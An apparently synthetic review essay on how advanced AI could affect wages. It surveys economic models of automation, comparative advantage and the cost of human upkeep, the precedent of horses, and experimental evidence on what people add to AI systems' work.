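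Saving counteracts the fall in wages, because more capital makes labor scarce again. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, some work always remains, and investment can keep wages rising. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing if machines take over less than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at about 9 percent. If there is a limit, machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse however much people save. The argument for a limit is that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing.

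In one simulation, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by roughly 2 percent a year, much as they did in the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on a long list of harder tasks. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

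Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If minerals or some other resource in fixed supply account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even if some tasks always require people. But if AI also automates research, general productivity can grow fast enough to raise wages again after they have collapsed.

How far wages would fall is much less certain than these simulations suggest. Trammell and Korinek later pointed out that production functions that fit today's economic data equally well give very different wages after full automation. They consider the initial rise in wages robust, but think that whether wages later fall depends on the details of the transition. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the low final wage is best read as an illustration.

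### Paid what the compute would cost

Wages might also stop growing without collapsing. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, unless the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. His examples are arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

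Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, their limited number would hold back the rest of the economy, and the work would become more valuable until it was worth using compute to do it. People might go on doing this work alongside machines. Some supplementary work might also be done only by people, because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

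Before this point, compute and human skill multiply each other's effect, and afterwards they only add to each other. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *v* × (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is the compute in machines, *C* is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and *v* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whose job would take ten units of compute frees those ten units for something else, so the worker's wage is ten times *v*. People who do supplementary work earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise a machine would be doing it.

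Labor's share of income can be no larger than *C*/(*Q* + *C*), which approaches zero as *Q* grows. A rough calculation shows how long that might take. Using an estimate that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If that continued, it would match 8 billion brains in about eight years, or in about sixteen using the highest brain estimate that Restrepo cites, which is a thousand times larger.

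The same formula shows how an economy can gain from human work without needing it. One way to measure AI's independence is the fraction of output it could produce alone, *Q*/(*Q* + *C*). As this fraction approaches 1, every worker still adds something to output and earns a wage. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the AGI economy nobody would miss them.

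Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot lower total wages below their level before AGI. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. If the AGI economy is efficient, moving workers into that zone cannot raise total output, so their work must be worth at least as much outside the zone as inside it. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also requires land, people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo still finds that the sum of wages and income from land would rise, but wages alone could fall, leaving workers who own no land worse off. The argument also uses an economy with no compute at all as its baseline, so wages could still fall from today's level.

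The effect on individual workers depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout, although people in some jobs lose income for a time. If compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose last remaining task is automated see their pay drop suddenly to the cost of the compute that can replace them.

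### A smaller share of a larger output

These models agree that labor's share of income would fall toward zero if machines could do everything. Wages would not necessarily fall too, because the average wage is total output times labor's share, divided by the number of workers, and output could grow faster than the share shrinks. The economist Philip Trammell makes this point in a post on full automation, by which he means that machines can produce everything people consume without human help and at a lower cost than labor.

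A simple production function from that post shows how it works. Let *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is the effective amount of capital, and keep *L* at 1. When *K* is 1, output is 4, the wage is 2 and labor's share is 50 percent. When *K* is 100, output is 121, the wage is 11 and labor's share is 9 percent. The machines could produce 100 of those 121 units alone, so they hardly need people, yet the wage is more than five times as high as when *K* is 1. Machines and people are gross substitutes here, but they remain slightly complementary, and with so much capital, even slight complementarity raises the wage a lot.

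Wages can also rise while labor's share of income falls if capital and labor are complements, as in the baseline case of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026). In that model, though, automation lowers wages when machines are perfect substitutes for people.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, and investment provides them with buildings and tools, wages end up where they started. If their skills are different, the existing workers gain as a group, though some lose. Crowding can lower wages, because more workers have to share a fixed amount of land and other natural resources. The owners of those resources now receive less than 5 percent of income for them, so crowding would have to become much more important to outweigh a sizeable complementarity between people and machines.

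Investment could also move away from the tools people use. Suppose some firms use only robots and others employ people who use equipment. As robots improve, owners shift capital toward the robot firms, leaving workers with less equipment. If equipment has an exponent of one-third in the production function of the firms that employ people, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

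Trammell also responds to the common argument that wages will fall because nobody will pay a person properly if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do that much, it becomes very valuable and its price rises, so the robot costs more to run. This reply is weaker if there are so many robots that each has too few natural resources to work with, or if electricity becomes very cheap to produce compared with other things. Even if wages rose, a falling labor share would matter because most income would go to whoever owned the machines.

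### New tasks

Past automation did not leave people short of work, partly because new kinds of work appeared. In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled technical progress as creating tasks as well as automating them. Trammell and Korinek describe later research that found this happening in practice, with new occupations such as web developer and data scientist making up for some of the lost jobs. They warn that counting how many of today's listed tasks AI can do may make full automation look closer than it is, because the list keeps growing.

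New tasks help workers only if people are better at them than machines. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is a new combination of old abilities. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new task, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine with all of those abilities could do the job as soon as it existed. Trammell and Korinek accept this as a basic limit, because people have a finite set of abilities. New tasks can therefore delay the end of complementarity while machines lack some human ability, which might be a long time, but they cannot prevent it once machines have every human ability.

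### Weak links

Complementarity between tasks gives people more protection than a count of automated tasks would suggest. Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links", since output cannot exceed what the scarcest one allows. They ask what would happen if machines suddenly did some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a fraction *s* of costs and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by

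(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise output by about 2 percent. Cognitive work that AI could do might account for half of what the economy pays for labor, or a third of all output. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, an infinite supply of this work would raise output by less than a fifth. But with σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. These calculations hold the output of every other task fixed, so they leave out whatever the displaced workers would produce.

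In a companion essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He expects growth to accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist (2026) discusses the essay in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* and finds the case for a slow start strong. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the idea that weak links limit growth.

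The same reasoning applies within a single job when doing one task badly spoils the value of the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model such work by multiplying the qualities of the different tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest, does them better and can earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

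Firms may still give AI tasks that people do better. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study jobs made up of steps in a fixed order. It can be cheaper to let AI run several steps in a row than to bring in a person for one in the middle. They find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones. People are therefore most likely to keep a step they do better when they also do the steps around it.

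### The last few tasks

The models differ most on whether machines will ever be able to do every essential task. Depending on the model, the assumption that they will takes the form of a ceiling on people's advantage, a limit on the complexity of tasks, or a finite amount of compute needed for all work.

| Model | If machines can eventually do everything essential | If some essential work always needs people |
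|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Wages fall with computer prices | Wages can keep rising |
| Korinek and Suh | Wages collapse to the return on capital | Wages can rise forever if investment keeps up with automation |
| Restrepo | Wages settle at the cost of the compute that replaces a worker | Ruled out by assumption |
| Jones and Tonetti | Labor's share of income falls to zero and growth explodes | Labor's share rises toward 100 percent and growth eventually slows |

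Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which machines keep improving at the rate they have in American private business since 1950, and show that the division of income between labor and capital can depend heavily on the last few tasks that need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, those tasks become so scarce compared with everything else that labor eventually receives nearly all income. If machines can do the last 3 percent too, capital receives all of it. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income stays at around 36 percent.

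For about 75 years, the growth rates in the three simulations are practically the same, so even with decades of good economic data, economists would not be able to tell which future was coming. But if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes grow without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti mark the numbers as preliminary. They estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic".

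None of these models can settle whether any task will always need people, because each assumes an answer. Evidence on what people still add to AI's work would have to come from observing people and AI working together. That evidence would show which tasks need people now, but it could not prove that any always will.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some work might stay human because customers want it to. Hanson suggested that being served by a real person may confer status. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to leave to people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Trammell and Korinek add childcare, sports, the arts and human oversight of AI. They note that people still spend a good deal on horses and sailboats, though engines have replaced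 both for most purposes.

This demand may be weaker than it looks. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh point out that human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are clearly fairer, and that people may one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Customers would be most likely to keep choosing humans where the person is part of what they are paying for, as in sport, and less likely where they mainly want a good result.

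Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to the rate that maximizes wage growth. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced, and the pressure to lift the restrictions would presumably grow as the loss does.

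Demand of this kind can support wages, but most of it would not make AI need people. The customers for human priests, athletes and nannies are other people, and a machine economy could run without the workers or their customers. Those customers can pay only if they have an income, such as a share in what the machines produce. Human oversight of AI is a partial exception. It could serve the AI economy itself if people kept the power to insist on it or if AI systems worked better with human judgment.

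## Comparative advantage and the cost of human upkeep

Even if machines become better than people at every task, people might keep well-paid jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) called this possible and perhaps even likely. Mohseni counts the argument as a version of the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other.

Smith's argument relies on comparative advantage, an idea that economists first used to explain trade between countries. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if making it means giving up less of other things than its trading partner would, even if the party is worse at making everything. Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway. Typing would take time away from making deals, which is worth far more, while the secretary gives up little by typing.

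### Smith's argument, step by step

1. AI is better than people at every task. Smith grants this for the sake of argument.
2. The world has a finite amount of compute at any moment. Human brains and muscles use none of it, so the limit applies to AI and not to people.
3. Compute that does one job cannot do another at the same time. Its real cost is the value of the best job it leaves undone, which economists call its opportunity cost.
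4. Owners therefore put compute to its most valuable uses and leave people the jobs where AI's lead is relatively small.
5. AI makes society much richer, so customers can pay well for whatever people still do.

In Smith's main example, a gigaflop of compute (a measure of computing speed) produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient.

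The example works only while compute is very expensive. If another gigaflop rented for $50 an hour, the patient would gain $950 from the AI appointment after paying for it, which is more than they would gain from seeing the human doctor for free.

The fifth step has a similar gap. Smith suggests that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They might, but they would still pick the AI doctor if it were better and cheaper, unless they specifically wanted a human one.

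### How much an hour of work could earn

Suppose an hour of compute can produce 100 reports or 100 repairs, and an hour of human work can produce 1 report or 10 repairs. Each repair means one fewer report from the AI but only a tenth of a report less from the person, so the person has the comparative advantage in repairs.

If the person spends an hour making ten repairs that AI would otherwise have made, that frees six minutes of compute. AI can use that time to write ten reports, whereas the person could have written only one in the hour.

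But nobody will pay the person more for ten repairs than AI would charge, which is the price of six minutes of compute. In general, the most a person can earn per hour is

price of an hour of compute × (person's hourly output ÷ AI's hourly output)

for the task where that ratio is highest. Here the ratio is a tenth for repairs and a hundredth for reports. Suppose also that the person's upkeep, the land, food, energy and other resources needed to live, costs $1 for each hour worked.

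| Price of an hour of compute | Most the person can earn per hour | Left after upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| $10 | $1.00 | Nothing |
| $2 | $0.20 | A shortfall of $0.80 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row, because an hour of repairs always frees enough compute for ten reports. When compute costs $2, a report costs 2 cents. An hour's pay still buys ten reports, but the worker can afford only a fifth of the food they need.

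Whether a wage covers upkeep therefore depends on the price of compute relative to the price of the things people need to live. If AI made food and housing so cheap that upkeep fell to 10 cents, a wage of 20 cents would be enough. In Restrepo's model, the same ceiling applies to wages across the whole economy.

### Will compute stay expensive?

Some of Smith's readers objected that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replied that no amount of compute could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society demands more AI, and the opportunity cost of using AI for anything but its best uses keeps rising.

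This reply confuses the total value of compute with the price of an hour of it. As compute becomes more plentiful, people use it for less valuable jobs, and the least valuable of those jobs sets the price. Total spending on AI can therefore grow enormously while an hour of compute gets cheaper. Competition also pushes the price toward the cost of supplying another hour. If an hour of compute rented for $50 and cost $2 to supply, investors would keep building data centers until most of the difference was gone. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct response to Smith, argues more broadly that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable.

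Smith's better argument is that compute may be hard to expand. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive to build. But a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice as much computing power. In Trammell and Korinek's figures, the capacity of the world's Nvidia chips doubles about every ten months, which suggests that bottlenecks have not yet limited supply much.

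### Land and energy

Smith grants one large exception. A shortage of compute protects human workers because they do not use it, but they would have to compete with AI for scarce energy. If owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up energy prices until people cannot afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Smith writes that it could then make economic sense to starve people to produce more AI.

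He points to milder precedents in which distant buyers outbid local people for something they needed. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of how lopsided the incentives to trade can be. A person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets twice as many hamburgers for the same energy, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, but the AI saves only 10 joules by trading, whereas it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used.

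Trading with people can therefore be better for an AI than ignoring them, but having their resources would be better still. Even if the AI bought those resources rather than stealing them, people could be hurt, because in an ordinary market whoever can make 500 videos with a supply of energy can outbid someone who can make only one. People who own the energy would do well from the sale, while those who have only their labor to sell would have to pay the higher price for energy.

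Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, by limiting the resources AI can use or by taxing its owners. When he republished the essay two years later, he put more weight on this point. He wrote that readers could take the essay as a case for laws to stop data centers from using too much of the land and energy that people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Such laws could support wages by keeping compute expensive and human upkeep cheap. High wages would then depend on political decisions as well as comparative advantage.

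### Wages below subsistence

Comparative advantage guarantees that two parties can gain something from trade if trading itself costs nothing. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage does not determine the level of wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses there is about a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and about a two in three chance that this will happen within 100 years.

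Barnett treats AGI as a huge addition to the supply of labor. One version of his production function resembles Hanson's, with land (*W*) in place of ordinary computers:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c

As before, *Y* is output, *A* is technology and *K* is other capital, while *L* combines people and AGI. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is proportional to *Y*/*L*. Barnett does not estimate the exponents, so this example uses 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies the labor supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling *A* would offset that.

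The short-run danger in this model is that companies can add AGI workers much faster than they can add factories and railroads. Barnett thinks faster innovation might well outweigh this for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks innovation has to end eventually, while land stays scarce. Technology that improved by just 1 percent a year would be about 10^129 times as productive after 30,000 years, which he regards as physically absurd. This argument is persuasive about the very distant future but less informative about the next 100 years, unless AI makes most of the possible discoveries within that time.

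The most important part of Barnett's argument may be that AGI could lower the wage floor. In an economy where only people work, wages cannot stay below subsistence indefinitely, because workers would die, labor would become scarcer, and the survivors' pay would rise. If AGI can replace the workers who die, labor does not become scarcer, and the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of running an AGI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

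One objection is that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. They would be only if AI were better than people by the same factor at every task. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes, and AI's strengths differ from people's much more than those two groups' strengths differ from each other. When AI's lead varies by task, more AI lets people specialize, which raises the amount an extra person adds to output. But pay can still fall, because the price of that output can fall faster than the amount rises. In the example of reports and repairs, AI's lead is a hundredfold in one and tenfold in the other, and the person's pay still drops to 20 cents when compute costs $2.

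Barnett himself lists several things that could keep wages up, including laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government. He is also fairly optimistic about living standards, because wages are only one kind of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could push wages below subsistence and still make most people much better off, partly through income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

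### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls or leaving the kitchen. People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace argues that this comparison rests on a misunderstanding of ants.

Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. With a little extra to draw them away from foraging, their wage might be $5 a day. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at roughly 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so the ants would be much cheaper.

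According to Grace, people don't make deals with ants because they can't communicate with them, and ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep an agreement. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this barrier. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, since ants can do things that people can't.

Communication may not be enough, though. A colony that understood the offer would still have to plan the cleaning, judge when the floor was clean and cope if someone moved the trash can. Hiring the ants would also make sense only if no machine could do the job for less. Grace's ants are attractive workers because they are so cheap to feed. People would plan, judge and cope far better than ants, but they could cost more than an efficient machine.

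Supervision, mistakes and delays can also wipe out the gain that comparative advantage is supposed to guarantee. In the example of reports and repairs, the person's hour frees six minutes of compute. If AI spends three of those minutes explaining the job and checking the result, the most the person can earn with compute at $50 an hour falls from $5 to $2.50. If it spends more than six, the person isn't worth employing even for free. One mistake that ruins $5 worth of parts would also cancel the benefit of a whole hour. And the person takes an hour to do what AI could do in six minutes, which matters if other work has to wait for the repairs.

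### What happened to horses

People communicated with horses well enough to work with them for thousands of years but still replaced most of them. Csorba (1959) reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell 87 percent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The 1959 farm census in USDA's *Horses and Mules* counted just under 3 million. Slaughterhouses turned about 40 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms from 1948 to 1958 into animal food.

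For a long time before that, new technology had been good for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how inventions such as canals made them more productive, and how new tasks appeared when railroads took over old ones. As late as 1915, a booklet advertising tractors assured farmers that some horses would always be necessary. The usual economic argument is that displaced workers find new jobs because cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* notes that this argument would have applied just as well to horses.

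*Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below 2 million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed". Smith thinks feed mattered less than stable space in cities and the human time horses took up. In either case, a horse's work was no longer worth its upkeep, although the horse presumably still had a comparative advantage in something.

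Horses kept an edge over engines in some jobs and some places, but most of them still lost their work. In 1956, according to Csorba, horses still pulled the machines that planted about 12 percent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but only about 2 percent of the land sown with grain drills. They also lasted longer in the South, where many cotton and tobacco farms were too small to justify buying a tractor. These records do not fit well with an argument that defenders of human work sometimes make, that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people will vary.

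A stronger reply is that people can use new technology to become more productive, as farmers did with tractors and horses could not. In a toy model from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, people can stay employed at wages above subsistence indefinitely if technology that makes them more productive improves fast enough compared with technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1 or 2 percent a year and the second by 10 percent or more, human labor eventually becomes obsolete. The ability to learn new work also helps, though retraining is slow. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine and then, ten years later, becoming too valuable elsewhere to spend on patients, by which time the medical schools would have withered.

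Perhaps the most important difference between people and horses is that people can own property and vote. People who own land, data centers or other capital can live on the income even if nobody will pay for their labor, and they can spend some of it on things that other people make. Voters can tax AI's owners or keep land and energy for human use. These options remain even if people's work is worth less than the cost of their upkeep, as long as their property rights and votes still count. Smith worries that AI might one day successfully demand to own its own means of production.

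Horses eventually recovered some of their numbers. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put the American population at about ten million, including horses kept off farms. People now keep most horses for riding, sport and company rather than for pulling plows or wagons, and pay for their upkeep because they like having them around.

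## What people still add to the work of AI: the evidence

To find out whether people still add anything to an AI system's work, researchers have to compare a person working with the AI against the same AI working alone. The two often work on the same task and produce a single result, so it can be hard to see whether the person is still needed. Testing AI against people doesn't settle the question, because AI may be much better than people at a task and still do it better with their help.

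### A test for what people add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people classified pictures of birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Some participants worked alone, and others saw an AI system's answer before giving their own.

| Percent correct | Bird pictures | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 81 | 55 |
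| AI alone | 73 | 73 |
| Person with AI | 90 | 69 |
| What AI added to the person | +9 | +14 |
| What the person added to AI | +17 | −4 |

AI helped people with both tasks, and more with the hotel reviews than with the birds. People helped AI only with the birds, and the AI would have done better on the hotel reviews if nobody had been able to overrule it.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for cases where a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the combination also does better than AI alone. A company that finds its staff do better work with AI has measured augmentation, which can be large even if the staff add nothing to what the AI would have done by itself.

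A full test would also include cost. Suppose a human reviewer catches one more error in every hundred answers than AI alone, but a second AI system could catch two more for the same money. The reviewer would not be worth hiring, despite improving on AI alone, because the second system would catch more errors.

### Chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess," in which each player could consult a computer during the game. His first match, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, ended in a 3–3 draw, though he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had apparently removed much of the difference between the two men. But neither man played against a computer alone, so the match could not show whether either was improving on his computer's play.

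Freestyle tournaments came closer to the right comparison, because people, computers and teams of both could all enter. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs using three computers, beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, ordinary for club players. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals.

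Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than either chess skill or computing power. The tournament result suggests that people could add something to computers' play in 2005, although luck can have a large effect in a single knockout tournament.

ChessBase's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes a game from a later event that shows one way they did it. A team attacked a chess program that could search about ten moves ahead. The attack depended on a sacrifice just beyond that range, and by the time the program detected the danger, it had no defense left.

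People needed time to find such ideas. The second tournament gave each player 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. Arno Nickel reported that the organizers would probably return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move for the third, so that people could play "a more constructive role" against programs that competed alone.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study from about 2013, used a newer chess program to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players, most of them teams, chose the newer program's preferred move more often and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by average error size. The two groups also used different programs and time limits. By this evidence, people added something in those years, but probably not much.

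In February 2010, the mathematician Timothy Chow wrote that advanced chess had not taken off because what a person could contribute "keeps shrinking" (Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*). He expected future improvements to come mainly from the machines. Six years later, he cited an interview with a leading correspondence player as evidence that people could still contribute when they had days to spend on a move.

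The human contribution to computer-assisted chess was already shrinking at ordinary tournament speeds by 2010, but it lasted until at least 2016 in correspondence games. Programs have become far stronger since then, and a person who overrules one in an ordinary game today will usually make a worse move. Top correspondence games now mostly end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the person is still helping.

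### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues also combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set yielded 370 comparisons. The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. It divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

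| Person with AI, compared with | Which results | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of person and AI | Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of person and AI | Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
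| The better of person and AI | Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of person and AI | AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination compared more favorably on creative tasks than on decisions, and the difference was statistically significant. But only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to rule out an average gain of zero.

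The results differed most by whether the person or the AI performed better alone. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. People who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

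A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's wrong answers but also changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones can help a weak AI and harm a strong one.

| AI's right answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 18 | 932 |
| 960 | 20 | 19 | 961 |
| 990 | 5 | 20 | 975 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the reviewer might change to wrong ones. Beyond about 96 percent accuracy, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. To keep helping, the reviewer would have to become more reliable or check only answers that are especially likely to be wrong.

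Despite the losses in these experiments, the people may have known something useful, and a better division of labor might have used it without letting them spoil the AI's good answers. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a small average gain, but it could easily have been due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that both people and AI could attempt alone, so they left out work that neither can do without the other. Their results are also dated, because AI has improved enormously since June 2023. Many tasks that people then did better than AI have presumably moved into the group where people made the result worse. But comparing different tasks at one time doesn't establish how results will change as AI improves, and how people and AI work together has changed too.

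### Medicine and mathematics

Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared its AI system MAI-DxO with general physicians but did not test them together. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI got 80 percent right and the physicians 47 percent.

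Whether a physician could improve on the AI depends on which cases each gets wrong. The AI missed 20 of every 100 emergency cases. If physicians did as well on those 20 as on the rest, they would get about 9 right, and a team that always chose the right answer whenever either had it could reach 89 percent. If physicians solved only cases that the AI also solved, they could not improve its accuracy. Either way, a real team would not always choose correctly, so it could do worse than the AI alone.

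In mathematics, machines may take over even the checking. OpenAI wrote that expert oversight "remains essential" when scientists use GPT-5, a model from 2025, partly because the model sometimes produced proofs that looked plausible but were wrong. But a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and AI systems now write proofs of major results in this form. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. That is much less work than checking the proof, though an error in the statement can make the whole proof useless.

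### How much AI does unaided

*Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest figures on how often its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finish research work without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

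Agents' success depended even more on the kind of task than on its length. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise could come from researchers learning what agents are good at. The figures also cover only AI working alone, with no human-AI team for comparison. When an agent fails, a person may rescue the work, but a second attempt or a model released soon after might have done so too. At most, we can conclude that OpenAI's agents could not yet do most of this work reliably by themselves, and that the part they could do was growing quickly.

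*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". In a hypothetical survey question, though, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the coding agents. That answer suggests that agents already add more than many colleagues do, but it isn't evidence of how well the agents would work without any researchers.

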